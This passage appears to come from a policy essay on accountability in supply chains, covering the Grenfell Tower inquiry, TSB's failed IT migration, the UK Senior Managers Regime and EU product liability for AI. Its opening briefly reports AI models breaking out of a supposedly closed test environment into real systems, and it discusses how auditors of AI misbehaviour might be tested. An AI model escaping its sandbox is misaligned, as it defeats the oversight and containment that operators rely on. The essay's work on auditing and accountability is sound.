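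Some parts of AI safety can be measured, though. An inspector can check whether a company keeps its agents' logs, what share of their activity it monitors, and whether a supposedly closed test environment has an internet connection. That last check would have been useful to Anthropic before its models broke into real systems. A second auditor could repeat all three checks and get the same answers.

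A regulator may also be able to test auditors on the harder questions. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which whoever employs an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could similarly have a company plant examples of misbehaviour in a model's records, then count how many the auditor found. The regulator could use the count to pay accurate auditors more, even without an agreed measure of misalignment. But the count would only measure how well auditors find the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody had thought to plant.

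## Grenfell Tower and the construction supply chain

Building products have standard tests with a pass mark, which AI safety mostly lacks. Those tests did not protect the residents of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of council flats in west London. On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire on the fourth floor reached the outside wall, spread up cladding that contractors had finished installing the year before, and killed 72 people.

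A public inquiry led by Martin Moore-Bick, a retired judge, spent seven years investigating how that cladding came to be on the tower. Its final report, published in September 2024, describes a supply chain in which nearly everyone relied on someone else's checks. The chain was at least as long as the one behind most AI products.

### What each party left to the others

| Party | Its part | What it left to others |
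|---|---|---|
| Tenant management organisation (client) | Ran the tower for the council and ordered the refurbishment | Fire safety, to the firms it hired |
| Studio E (architect) | Designed the refurbishment | The safety of the cladding, to the fire consultant and the cladding specialist |
| Exova (fire consultant) | Wrote the fire safety strategy | Sending it details of the cladding, to the design team |
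| Rydon (main contractor) | Took on both design and construction | The detailed design, to the architect and subcontractors |
| Harley (cladding subcontractor) | Designed the details of the cladding and installed it | Fire safety, to the rest of the team and finally to building control |
| Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan (manufacturers) | Made the panels and insulation | Choosing a safe combination, to the designers |
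| Certifiers | Vouched for the products | Disclosing the test results, to the manufacturers |
| The council's building control department | Checked the work against the regulations | Choosing suitable materials, to the designers |
| Central government | Wrote the guidance on the regulations | Interpreting it correctly, to the industry |

Exova's work shows how a safety check could be missed without anyone deciding to skip it. Exova wrote in its 2013 strategy that the refurbishment would not make fire more likely to spread up the outside of the building, and that a later version would confirm this. It never wrote that version, and nobody insisted on it.

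The inquiry found that the architect, the main contractor and the cladding subcontractor had not properly understood what their contracts required. Each assumed that fire safety was another firm's job. They don't seem to have divided the work this way to escape blame, but the division was effective for that after the fire.

### How bad test results became good certificates

The outer panels were two thin sheets of aluminium around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. Arconic sold them either as flat panels riveted to the wall or folded into trays, called cassettes, that hung on rails. A French laboratory tested both forms in 2005 and stopped the cassette test early because the cassettes burned so badly.

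Arconic kept this result from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private body that certifies building products. In 2008 the BBA certified that both forms could be regarded as having a "Class 0" surface, the rating specified in government guidance for the outside of tall buildings. The cladding on Grenfell Tower used the cassette form. Arconic denies that it sold an unsafe product.

Celotex, which made most of the insulation behind the panels, failed a full-scale fire test in early 2014. It passed a second test that May after adding fire-resistant boards near the temperature sensors. It left the boards out of its description of the test and sold the insulation as acceptable for buildings over 18 metres tall. The result applied only to the exact wall tested, which had cement-based outer panels. Celotex stated in its literature that the designer would have to consider any change to the wall's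 components, which put the responsibility on the customer.

Kingspan, whose insulation made up a small part of the wall, changed its product after a successful test in 2005. It kept citing that test for years, even though the new version had burned badly in later tests.

The inquiry found that all three manufacturers had behaved dishonestly, but held that their dishonesty should not have succeeded. It blamed the BBA for incompetence and for being too ready to accommodate the manufacturers, who paid for its certificates. (The Gujarat experiment removed the same incentive from pollution audits.) Another certifier, which represented council building inspectors, had approved insulation in terms the evidence didn't support. Government officials had known since 2001, from a test they commissioned, that panels of this type could burn violently, but they neither published the result nor tightened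 the guidance.

Relying on a certificate is a policy strategy in Hood's sense, and usually a reasonable one, since architects cannot fire-test a full-size wall for every project. The inquiry still criticised the designers, because a competent firm would have noticed that the documents did not cover the wall it was building. Each party had passed on the favourable result without the conditions attached to it.

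### The merry-go-round

In June 2018 Richard Millett, the inquiry's lead lawyer, asked the parties not to indulge in "a merry-go-round of buck-passing". When the hearings on the refurbishment opened in January 2020, he told them they had done it anyway. According to the trade magazine Construction Management, he said that anyone who believed the firms' statements would have to conclude that nobody had made a serious mistake. Celotex had admitted a few things but denied that they had contributed to the disaster. *Grenfell Tower firms accused of merry-go-round of buck passing* (Morby, 2020) reports that the only clear exception was the council's building control department, which accepted that it had failed.

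Nearly three years of hearings did not change the firms' position much. BBC News' *Grenfell Tower Inquiry* reports that Millett used the same phrase in his closing statement in 2022. By then he could add that many of the organisations had known the risks well and all ought to have known.

The witnesses had good reason to admit little, because the police were already investigating. A witness at a British public inquiry can refuse to answer a question if the answer might incriminate them. In early 2020, just before staff from the firms were due to testify, their lawyers warned that many would use this right unless the Attorney General promised not to use their answers against them. Survivors were angry, but Moore-Bick forwarded the request because he thought he would learn much less without the promise. In February, the Attorney General agreed that prosecutors would not use witnesses' testimony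 at the hearings as evidence against them.

Australian law automatically gave the Robodebt witnesses similar protection, whereas the British government had to promise it in exchange for answers. That promise was narrow, so prosecutors could still use emails, contracts and test reports, as well as what one witness said about another. The inquiry also could not compel witnesses abroad to attend, and several people from Arconic's French business refused.

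### Criminal charges

The police waited for the inquiry's final report before completing their files, so the inquiry delayed any punishment as well as restricting the evidence for it. On 30 September 2026 they asked prosecutors to consider charges, according to Reuters' *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* (2026). Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people* lists the possible offences as corporate manslaughter, gross negligence manslaughter, fraud, misconduct in public office, and health and safety offences. Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026) notes that the organisations in the files include the housing ministry and the borough council.

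Nobody has been charged. The police have only passed their evidence to prosecutors, although The Week's *A timeline of Grenfell* (2026) refers to charges "filed". Prosecutors have promised decisions before 14 June 2027, the tenth anniversary of the fire.

Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial* expect these cases to be hard to build because there are many possible defendants and the chains of responsibility are complex. The inquiry could spread its criticism over a dozen organisations, but a prosecutor has to prove the case against each defendant separately, and each can tell the jury that it reasonably relied on the others. For corporate manslaughter, the prosecutor must also show that the way senior managers ran the company was a substantial part of the failure, which is harder when the mistakes arose in dealings between companies.

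The civil claims moved faster, and in 2023 about 900 bereaved people, survivors and residents settled with the companies and public bodies for a reported £150 million. The settlement spared the claimants a trial, but it also meant no court had to decide how much each defendant was to blame.

### The Building Safety Act 2022

Parliament passed the Building Safety Act 2022 before the inquiry finished. The Act and its regulations give the client, the main designer, the main contractor and everyone working under them their own legal duties. The client must appoint a principal designer and a principal contractor, who must ensure that the design and the construction comply with building regulations. At Grenfell, Studio E could say that fire safety was for the specialists. A principal designer can still take specialist advice, but must make sure that somebody has actually given it.

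The strictest rules apply to residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall. Developers need a regulator's approval before they start building and again before anyone moves in. Once people live there, an "accountable person" must assess and manage the risks of fire and structural failure. That person is whoever owns the shared parts of the building or has to repair them. It is often a company, whereas Britain's banking rules put duties on named individuals.

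The Act also requires a digital record of the building, known as the "golden thread". Those responsible must keep it up to date and pass it on when the building changes hands. At Grenfell, switching from zinc cladding to aluminium panels saved the client almost £300,000. A golden thread should have shown who approved the switch and what fire evidence they had seen. But it would also have included Celotex's misleading account, with nothing to show that it was misleading. Such a record therefore needs the full test reports held by the manufacturers, including the failures.

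The Act gives people living in badly built homes longer to sue under the Defective Premises Act, which requires builders and designers to make homes fit to live in. The limit was six years. It is now 30 years if the claim arose before June 2022 and 15 if it arose later. Manufacturers can also be liable if they sold a product with misleading claims and it helped to make a home unfit to live in.

### Making the rest of the group pay

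More time to sue helps little if the builder has no money. Property groups often set up a separate company for each development, take out the profits and wind the company up. This is an agency strategy that needs no excuse after a failure, because the company that would have to answer for it no longer exists.

The Act lets the High Court make a building liability order, which extends one company's liability for safety defects to its associates. Two companies are associated if one controls the other or a third controls both. They need only have been associated at some point between the start of the work and the order, so a group can't escape liability by selling the subsidiary. The court can make the order only if it considers it "just and equitable".

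The first order came in December 2024, in *381 Southwark Park Road RTM Company Limited v Click St Andrews Limited* (Jefford, 2024). A company had been created solely to buy a London block, develop its top floor and sell it on. It left the building with poor fire protection and weak beams, then went into liquidation. The judge made its parent company liable to the flat owners.

The flat owners may not have gained much. Most of their personal losses came from water that got into the building in 2021, and Jefford held that the order could not cover those losses because they had nothing to do with fire or collapse. There was also considerable doubt about whether the parent had any money. Jefford did not think this was a reason to refuse the order, but the flat owners still needed to find a company that could pay.

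*Crest Nicholson v Ardmore*, decided in April 2026, concerned a larger group of companies. The developer, Crest Nicholson, said the walls of 19 blocks of flats that Ardmore Construction had built in Portsmouth were a fire risk. In 2019 Ardmore's owners had added new companies to the group, partly to keep old liabilities away from new business. In August 2025, the day after Ardmore Construction went into administration, a form of insolvency, an adjudicator ordered it to pay about £14.9 million. Adjudicators give quick rulings that bind the parties unless a court later decides otherwise.

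In *Crest Nicholson Regeneration Limited & Ors v Ardmore Construction Limited (in Administration)*, the judge, Constable (2026), accepted that the reorganisation was lawful and that its timing was a coincidence. But he gave weight to its effect of separating the group's money from the claims against it. He made seven associated companies jointly and severally liable for the £14.9 million, and for anything more that a later trial might find Ardmore Construction owed for safety defects. Gowling WLG, in *High Court grants anticipatory and adjudication BLOs in Crest Nicholson v Ardmore*, expects this to become a leading judgment. It allows a claimant to find out, before spending years on a trial, whether anyone solvent will have to pay.

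The group's argument deserves some sympathy, but somebody has to pay for the repairs, and flat buyers and taxpayers had even less to do with the defects. Ardmore Construction had traded for decades and was not a shell. It spent more than £100 million on repairs, much of it from insurers, before its money ran out. It had also priced its work when claims expired after six years. Law360's *Building Safety Act Raises Construction Biz Insolvency Risk* reports lawyers' concern that the Act is pushing firms with thin profit margins towards insolvency.

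In a third case, the government had paid for repairs to seven buildings in Manchester and tried to recover almost £50 million from eleven companies and other bodies connected with the developer, Urban Splash. It used a related power, the remediation contribution order, which a tribunal can make against developers, landlords and their associates. In November 2026 the tribunal made orders against only five of the eleven, which shows that this liability has limits. The developer must repay almost £46 million, according to Law360's *Developer Ordered To Repay £46M In Fire Safety Test Case*.

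Two of those that escaped belonged to an investment fund. *Judgment handed down in one of 'The Lawyer's Top 20 Cases'* (Bailey, 2026), published on the website of the chambers whose barrister represented them, explains why. One was not an associate of the developer, because control means "practical command rather than influence" and the fund made its own decisions. The other was technically an associate because it shared a director with the developer, but the tribunal thought it unfair to charge investors who had no real connection with the buildings.

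Claimants also have to find out who the associates are. The Act lets courts order companies to disclose this, but CMS's *The "just and equitable" test for Building Liability Orders* warns that a court decision has made it harder for claimants to get the information before they have proved the original company liable.

### Passing the bill up the chain

The Supreme Court's May 2025 decision in *URS v BDW* dealt with firms that have no common owner. BDW, a large housebuilder, found structural design faults in blocks it had already sold, and it paid to repair them. None of the homeowners had sued, and at the time any claim would have been too late. BDW then sued URS, the engineers who had designed the structures. URS argued that BDW had spent the money voluntarily.

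The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of URS Corporation Ltd v BDW Trading Ltd* (2025) explains that the court rejected this as a general defence. BDW had strong reasons to act, since people might have died if it had left the buildings alone. The court also held that the 30-year limit applies to firms' claims against each other that depend on the Defective Premises Act, as well as to homeowners' claims. Otherwise a developer might have to pay for a fault and recover nothing from the engineer who caused it.

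A firm that has paid for repairs can therefore seek a contribution from any other firm liable for the same damage, without waiting for a homeowner to sue. If repairs cost £10 million and a court holds the engineer 70% responsible, the developer can recover £7 million. BDW had not yet won its money, because the Supreme Court left a trial to decide whether BDW's repairs were reasonable. The ruling matters for blame avoidance because it removes a reason to do nothing. Under the rule URS wanted, a developer that fixed a dangerous building quickly would have been worse off than one that waited for a lawsuit.

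Manufacturers can be held liable too. In June 2026 a court ordered a German company to pay for repairs to an unsafe block with a defective render system, after the contractor Mulalley brought a £1.8 million claim (Construction Enquirer, *Mulalley wins £1.8m claim over defective tower render system*, 2026).

### Slow repairs and slow approvals

Deciding who pays has not led to quick repairs. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, reported in November 2024 that work had started on only about half of the 4,771 buildings in the government's repair programmes. It estimated that up to 60% of the buildings with dangerous cladding might not have been identified, and that repairs could last until 2035.

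Requiring approval before building has also caused delays. In 2025 developers of new tall blocks often waited more than 30 weeks for a decision that the regulator was supposed to make in 12. Some applications were poor, and the regulator was short of specialists. Major work on existing tall blocks needs approval too, so slow decisions also delay repairs to buildings where people already live.

In October 2026 the UK government introduced a bill to speed up repairs to unsafe cladding, with criminal penalties for people who obstruct them (Law360, *UK Introduces Legislation To Speed Unsafe Cladding Repairs*). Lawyers in Law360's *Building Safety Bill Tightens Liability But Delays May Persist* expect the bill to make costs easier to recover but not to remove some of the biggest practical causes of delay.

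### What AI law could borrow

The golden thread would suit AI. A record kept with each model could show which version the developer had tested, with which safeguards and for what uses, and which tests the model had failed. The integrator would add its own instructions and results before passing the record to the deployer. The supermarket with the hiring tool could then see that the developer had never tested the model on job applications, much as Harley could have seen that nobody had tested Celotex's insulation behind Arconic's panels. The law would need to penalise leaving out bad results, because a supplier can mislead a customer without writing anything false.

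Liability for associated companies would also transfer easily to AI. An AI group could put a risky product into a small subsidiary with no assets, and a version of the building liability order would let the victim claim from the parent. It would help less with relationships more typical of AI. A cloud company that owns a quarter of a developer and supplies all its computers has plenty of influence, but the Manchester tribunal's test requires command. Integrators and deployers usually don't share an owner with the developer. *URS v BDW* is the useful precedent for them. A deployer that withdraws a harmful system and compensates people before anyone sues should be able to recover a share from the firms upstream, regardless of those firms' standard terms.

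The rules that depend on a building staying the same work badly for AI. In Portsmouth, experts could take samples from walls almost ten years after the builders finished. A developer may have replaced an AI model several times before a victim learns of the harm, so a 30-year right to sue would be nearly useless unless someone had to keep the old model, its instructions and its logs.

An AI developer can correct a model for every customer overnight with a remote update, whereas repairing thousands of blocks of flats requires scaffolding. But remote updates also let the developer change a model after a customer has tested it. Kingspan's old test result became misleading only after the company made and sold new insulation, while an AI developer can make an integrator's test results out of date without the integrator doing anything or even noticing.

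Approval before use would therefore need a rule for which updates require new approval. A 30-week wait for every update would stop developers from fixing dangerous faults promptly, but if updates never needed approval, the model in use would soon differ from the one that was approved. A workable rule might let developers release urgent safety fixes at once and report them afterwards, but require new tests before an update that gives the model new abilities or access to more systems.

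## A named manager for outsourced technology: TSB and Britain's banking rules

The building firms at Grenfell could each say that fire safety was someone else's job. Since March 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required British banks to decide in advance which executive is accountable for each part of the business, and to tell their regulators. The regime puts duties on individuals, unlike the Automated Vehicles Act, which puts them on a named company.

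The best test of the regime for outsourced technology came from TSB, a British high-street bank. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system built by a sister company, and the move disrupted services for 1.9 million of them. Regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million and its chief information officer £81,620.

### Why Britain began naming managers

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators found it very hard to punish the people who had run the failed banks. Boards and committees had made many of the important decisions together, creating a problem of many hands. The regulator fined only one executive over the failure of HBOS, a bank that taxpayers helped to rescue. In 2013 a parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The committees had worked as an agency strategy,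 whether or not anyone intended this.

Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, describes the new rules as a shift from collective responsibility towards individual accountability. They have three main parts:

- Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person answers for.
- The bank keeps a responsibilities map showing how the managers' duties fit together, so that a regulator can spot a task that belongs to nobody.
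- Senior managers must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business follows the rules.

Two regulators enforce the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the safety of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat their customers.

A manager whose department fails has not breached the duty to take reasonable steps if she took proper care, so the duty is not strict liability. But it weakens the excuse of ignorance that protected ministers over Robodebt, because a manager who never asks whether a system works may be in breach for that reason alone.

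### The abandoned reversal of the burden of proof

The law Parliament passed in 2013 went further. If a bank broke the rules in a senior manager's area, regulators could have punished the manager unless she proved that she had taken reasonable steps. Banks lobbied against this reversal of the burden of proof, and some lawyers argued that it might breach the right to a fair trial. The government abandoned the reversal in October 2015, before it took effect. It was planning to extend the regime to tens of thousands of other financial firms, many of them small, and thought the reversal would be disproportionate for them. Regulators therefore have to prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps.

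The reversal would have mattered most where records were missing. A bank holds nearly all the evidence about its own decisions, so a regulator may struggle to prove a case against a manager who wrote little down. Under the original law, missing records would have counted against the manager. The original law would also have given every manager a reason to document everything, and firms already complain about the regime's paperwork. The later change to the law probably made little difference in the TSB case, because the important documents had survived.

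### TSB's new computer system

Lloyds Banking Group split off TSB as a separate bank in 2014. TSB kept renting its computer systems from Lloyds, which it had the right to do until 2024. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, partly because it expected to save money by moving TSB to a version of Sabadell's own system. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2022), which explains TSB's fine, no British bank had attempted a move on this scale.

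Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, known as SABIS, agreed to design, build, test and run the new system. SABIS had never managed a large number of British suppliers, and it relied on 85 subcontractors with whom TSB had no direct contracts. TSB did not formally assess whether SABIS could do the job before committing to the project. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), which explains the fine on the chief information officer, attributes the bank's weak oversight to relying too heavily on SABIS because it belonged to the same group.

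TSB first planned to move its customers in November 2017. It later admitted that it had chosen this date "based on very little information", according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2022). In September 2017 TSB postponed the move. Nine days later it publicly announced that the move would happen in early 2018, almost a month before it finished the new plan. Work soon fell behind again, and tests that should have run in sequence ran at the same time.

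One shortcut in testing probably caused much of the disruption. The new system had two data centres running together, so customers could still use the bank if one failed. SABIS proposed running an important test on only one centre. TSB's technology staff agreed informally, kept no record of the decision and did not refer it to senior committees, because they saw it as a technical matter. After TSB moved to the new system, configuration errors across the two centres cut customers off from the app and the website. The FCA thinks testing both centres would probably have revealed the errors.

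### The assurances before the move

TSB could not return to the Lloyds system once it had moved, so it wanted proof beforehand that SABIS was ready. It received a series of assurances, each of which relied on an assurance from someone else.

| Who gave the assurance | Who relied on it | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Four critical subcontractors | SABIS | Statements of readiness, most of them listing unfinished tests or tasks |
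| SABIS | Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer | A letter of 5 April 2018 expressing confidence, with some tests unfinished and one subcontractor yet to reply |
| Abarca | TSB's board | One paragraph, dated 17 April, stating that SABIS was prepared |

SABIS did not ask the subcontractors for their statements until 4 April, the day before it wrote to Abarca. It told him it felt "comfortable" that the remaining tests would reveal no cause for concern. The last subcontractor replied on 10 April, the day the board committed TSB to leaving the Lloyds system.

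The board considered the final decision on 18 April, with a 972-page memorandum. Each senior executive had signed the same statement that their department was ready, but Abarca's had an extra paragraph about SABIS, which ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." SABIS's letter was in an electronic archive of evidence but not in the board papers. The board therefore received the favourable conclusion without its conditions, as decision-makers had with the certificates at Grenfell.

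### The failure and the fines

TSB moved its customers' data over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data arrived intact, but many customers could not log in. Their calls overloaded the phone lines, and they then queued in branches, where the computers were also failing. The problems affected all 550 branches, and TSB did not return to normal until 10 December.

In the first year the bank received 225,492 complaints and paid customers £32.7 million in redress. Finextra's *TSB fined £48.6 million over operational resilience failures* puts the total cost to TSB at £366 million and adds that the chief executive lost his job.

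In December 2022 the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million, but SABIS paid no fine. The Bank of England says TSB's fines would have totalled £69.5 million without a 30% discount for settling.

The PRA fined Abarca £81,620 in April 2023, five years after the failure. It calculated the fine as 15% of his £777,357 income for the previous tax year, or £116,600, less the same 30% discount. The fine equalled a little over five weeks of that income.

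### What Abarca failed to do

TSB's documents made Abarca accountable for building and carrying out the migration, so the PRA did not have to work out who had been in charge of SABIS. He and another manager shared responsibility for the outsourcing rules, but Abarca alone was responsible for the relationship with SABIS.

The PRA did not fine him for the faulty configuration. It fined him for how he supervised the supplier, and its criticisms were specific:

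- Some services, including the mobile app and cash machines, had moved to the new system early and run into trouble. Abarca did not have SABIS's abilities formally reassessed afterwards.
- He knew that some tests were unfinished when SABIS wrote its letter, but did not ask for an updated one in the 13 days before the board met.
- He did not check whether SABIS had questioned its subcontractors' statements, although he knew that TSB might not be able to see the risks they posed.
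- He told the board that it could rely on SABIS's confirmation without explaining why.

Much of the case depended on distinguishing what suppliers expected to do from what they had already done. The PRA described the letter and the subcontractors' statements as partly "forward looking statements of good intention". A supplier that wants to keep the work will usually give a bank the reassurance it asks for, so TSB needed a list of completed tests with their results.

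The PRA also said that contracts meeting the outsourcing rules were not enough, because the bank still had to supervise the supplier's work. It had to do so even though SABIS and TSB had the same owner. The PRA wrote that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities". This defeats the agency strategy in its usual form, because a manager who delegates the work must still answer for how they check it.

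### Whether the regime changes behaviour

Regulation Tomorrow's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) summarises the PRA's own review, which found that the regime had made it easier for firms and the PRA to hold people to account. About 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour.

That figure should be treated with caution. Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the PRA surveyed 120 firms, under a tenth of the 1,500 it might have asked. The firms were also answering their own regulator, and few banks would want to tell it that accountability had no effect on their executives. Reid's interviewees would discuss the regime only anonymously.

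Punishments are rare and slow. The best-known case before Abarca's was that of Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays. Regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. He was fined for something he had done himself, so the case showed little about managers who fail to supervise others. Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020) notes that the PRA sees the regime mainly as a tool for supervision and that it acknowledges cases take a long time.

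A small number of cases doesn't prove that the regime has failed, because a regulator that knows whom to call can ask awkward questions before anything breaks, without outsiders hearing about it. Neither the survey nor the list of fines shows how often this happens. A better test would compare similar firms with and without named managers. Britain made that comparison possible by applying the regime to banks first, then to insurers in 2018 and most other financial firms in 2019.

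### Scapegoats

Critics worry that a named manager becomes a convenient scapegoat. The TSB case gives this some support. Abarca was the only individual the regulators fined, although the FCA found that the board had not sufficiently challenged an overly ambitious timetable, which dated back to Sabadell's plans when it bought the bank.

He had considerable power, though, so he was not a moral crumple zone. He chaired the committee that oversaw the building and testing of the system, and he had been instrumental in postponing the original date. He could at least have refused to sign the paragraph about SABIS. He also knew the supplier unusually well because he had run its Spanish company before joining TSB. That history may have made him too trusting, but the PRA did not find that it had, and it did not accuse him of dishonesty or recklessness.

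The usual reply to the scapegoat objection is that naming a manager works only if that person has real authority and resources. Abarca's case fits this. It also suggests that other organisations have probably named the wrong person if the manager responsible for a system can't delay its launch, demand evidence from its supplier or pay for more tests.

A subtler risk is that the other executives stop asking questions once one of them is responsible. TSB's board relied on Abarca's assurance about SABIS without seeing the letter it was based on. The PRA seems unsure how serious this risk is. Bvalco's *Note on collective and individual accountability* reports that the PRA promised in its 2020 review to seek further views on whether the responsibilities of boards and individuals reinforce each other.

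### Defensive paperwork

Personal liability also gives managers a reason to collect documents that will protect them later, which is a policy strategy. TSB had the 972 pages, the matching statements and more than 40 reports on the migration from outside consultants. A director could have felt well informed without learning that SABIS's letter described unfinished tests.

But the same habit helped the regulators, because TSB had filed SABIS's letter as evidence of readiness and the PRA could compare it with what Abarca told the board. A signed statement of satisfaction mostly protects the people who receive it, but defensive records are useful if they contain the original evidence and somebody reads them before the decision.

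The regime may also make recruitment less diverse. DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* lists this among the unintended consequences the PRA found. A bank that fears blame for a bad appointment might well prefer candidates with conventional careers.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The government wants to halve the regime's burden. It consulted on changes in July 2025 and published its decisions in April 2026 in HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). Many of the complaints concerned the Certification Regime, which covers staff below the senior managers. Firms must certify every year that these staff are fit for their jobs, which large firms said meant thousands of assessments. Several respondents called the certificate a formality.

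The government intends to remove this requirement from statute and let the regulators design something lighter. It will also let firms appoint some senior managers without the regulators' prior approval, though those managers will have the same duties as the rest. HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* reports that the legislative changes were in a financial services bill by May 2026. The regulators have already changed the rules they control. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) lists changes to several senior roles, including the type Abarca held. Most of these changes have been in force since 24 April.

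Cutting the annual certificates seems unlikely to do much harm. The plan to repeal the detailed law on statements of responsibilities needs more care. Regulators will still be able to require the statements under their own rules, so the outcome depends on how precise those rules are. If Abarca's documents had given him only a general responsibility for technology, he could have argued that SABIS was the responsibility of the manager who shared the outsourcing duties. Some respondents also warned that fewer senior roles could overload the people who remain and make it harder for them to check anything properly.

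### Who answers for a bank's AI

Britain has no separate AI law for financial firms, so regulators apply the existing regime. They have not created a senior role for AI, and in many large firms responsibility for it will probably fall to the head of operations. In December 2025 an FCA official said the agency would use the regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving AI agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

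Managers complained that this told them who was responsible but not what they had to do. HFW's *AI in financial services* reports that the House of Commons Treasury Committee agreed in January 2026 that firms had "little practical clarity". The committee asked the FCA to state, by the end of the year, how much assurance it expects senior managers to obtain about AI that could cause harm, according to Addleshaw Goddard. A review for the FCA, published that summer, left the regime unchanged. But Freshfields (2026) says the review predicted that the regime would come under increasing pressure as AI systems begin to act on behalf of firms and customers.

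The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator warned firms against relying too heavily on these suppliers, a problem similar to the one TSB had with its outsourced technology. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said the guidance "shines little light on regulatory expectations" (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). On 24 November the FCA added that firms using AI agents, and their senior managers, keep all their regulatory obligations (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026).

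The TSB case clarifies some of what the guidance leaves vague. Suppose a bank buys an AI agent for handling customers' complaints, and the integrator selling it uses another company's model. The responsible manager should ask for the test results themselves and find out which tests are unfinished. She should have the supplier reassessed if a trial goes badly, and get an up-to-date confirmation just before the launch. If the integrator passes on the developer's assurances, she should ask what it did to check them.

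The manager may not get answers. TSB had a direct contract with SABIS, and both had the same owner, yet TSB still could not see enough of what the subcontractors were doing. A bank has much less influence over a large AI developer with thousands of customers. MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* reports that the FCA calls it a "challenge" for firms to judge whether suppliers' AI fits the firms' own risk limits. If the evidence isn't available, the reasonable step may be to keep the agent away from important decisions, and the manager needs enough authority to insist on that.

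The Treasury Committee also recommended that the government designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties. Regulators could then examine those providers directly instead of relying on what each bank's manager can persuade them to disclose.

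## Product liability along the AI supply chain

Britain's banking rules determine which manager answers to a regulator when outsourced technology fails, but not who compensates the people it harms. Product liability law does, and in Europe it now covers software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026. Liability is strict, so a claimant must prove a defect but not carelessness.

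AI models already on sale stay under the old law, but a software update may soon bring them under the Directive. The Directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, and an update can be a substantial modification if it changes what the product does and makes it more dangerous.

### A pill dispenser and the three firms behind it

Suppose an Irish firm makes a machine that stores a patient's tablets and releases them at the right times. The machine photographs the prescription and sends the picture to a large language model trained by an American developer. The model returns a schedule of doses. A French pharmacy chain rents the machine to patients under its own brand.

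The developer updates the model, and the new version reads "1.0" as "10". The machine gives a retired teacher ten heart tablets instead of one, leaving her with lasting injuries and losses of €1 million.

All three firms have something to say in their defence. The developer never meant its model to control medicine without a check. The Irish firm tested the machine thoroughly, but with the old version of the model. The pharmacy chain bought a tested product from a specialist.

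### Whom the patient can sue

The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which guides how courts read the law, treats software as a product whether it runs on a device, in the cloud or by subscription, and treats its developer as a manufacturer. The Directive excludes services as such, but it covers any digital service without which a product could not perform one of its functions. That includes the model here, even if the developer sells it as a service, because this machine can't schedule a dose without it.

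The patient can therefore sue all three firms. The Irish firm is liable as the manufacturer of the whole machine, including the parts it bought from others. The developer is liable as a component maker if its component was defective and made the machine defective. The pharmacy chain is liable because it put its own name on the machine. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about companies that sell AI agents under their own brand.

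If the chain had rented out the machine under the Irish firm's name, it would only have been a distributor. A distributor becomes liable if the patient can't identify a responsible firm in the EU, asks the distributor to name one or its own supplier, and the distributor fails to do so within a month. This rule limits an old agency strategy, in which a shop sends the customer to a manufacturer that nobody can find.

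Someone who substantially modifies a product without the manufacturer's consent, and then supplies it, also counts as a manufacturer. If the chain had retrained the model to recommend its own brand of tablets, it would be liable for the resulting harm unless it proved that the fault lay in a part it hadn't modified.

The developer's best defence is to show that the fault lay in the machine's design or in the Irish firm's instructions. Prompts will presumably cause disputes here. If the Irish firm had told the model to ignore punctuation, the developer would have a good defence. But because the developer has the burden of proof, a failure that nobody can explain doesn't excuse it.

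### Warnings, surprises and updates

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A warning alone doesn't make a dangerous product safe, so a label telling patients to check every dose wouldn't settle whether the product was defective. Manufacturers must also allow for foreseeable misuse, including by users who stop concentrating. Tesla's defence in Florida, that the manual told drivers to pay attention, would be weaker under this rule.

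The European Union's preamble also states that a manufacturer "that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. Calling its AI agent "rogue" would therefore not help a company much in a product liability case.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the product left their hands. They can't do so if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within their control. The developer kept the ability to update the model, so it can't escape liability by showing that the version the Irish firm first bought could read a decimal point.

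A firm can still avoid liability on the ground that nobody could have known about the defect, but it must prove that the most advanced scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control could not have revealed it. What the firm itself knew doesn't matter. The developer in this case would find that hard to prove, because a test with a few hundred prescriptions would probably have exposed the error. It might have a better chance if the failure appeared only after months of use, or when two AI systems interacted in a way nobody had studied.

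Governments can remove this defence. Finland has long excluded it, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering.

### Getting the records, or doing without them

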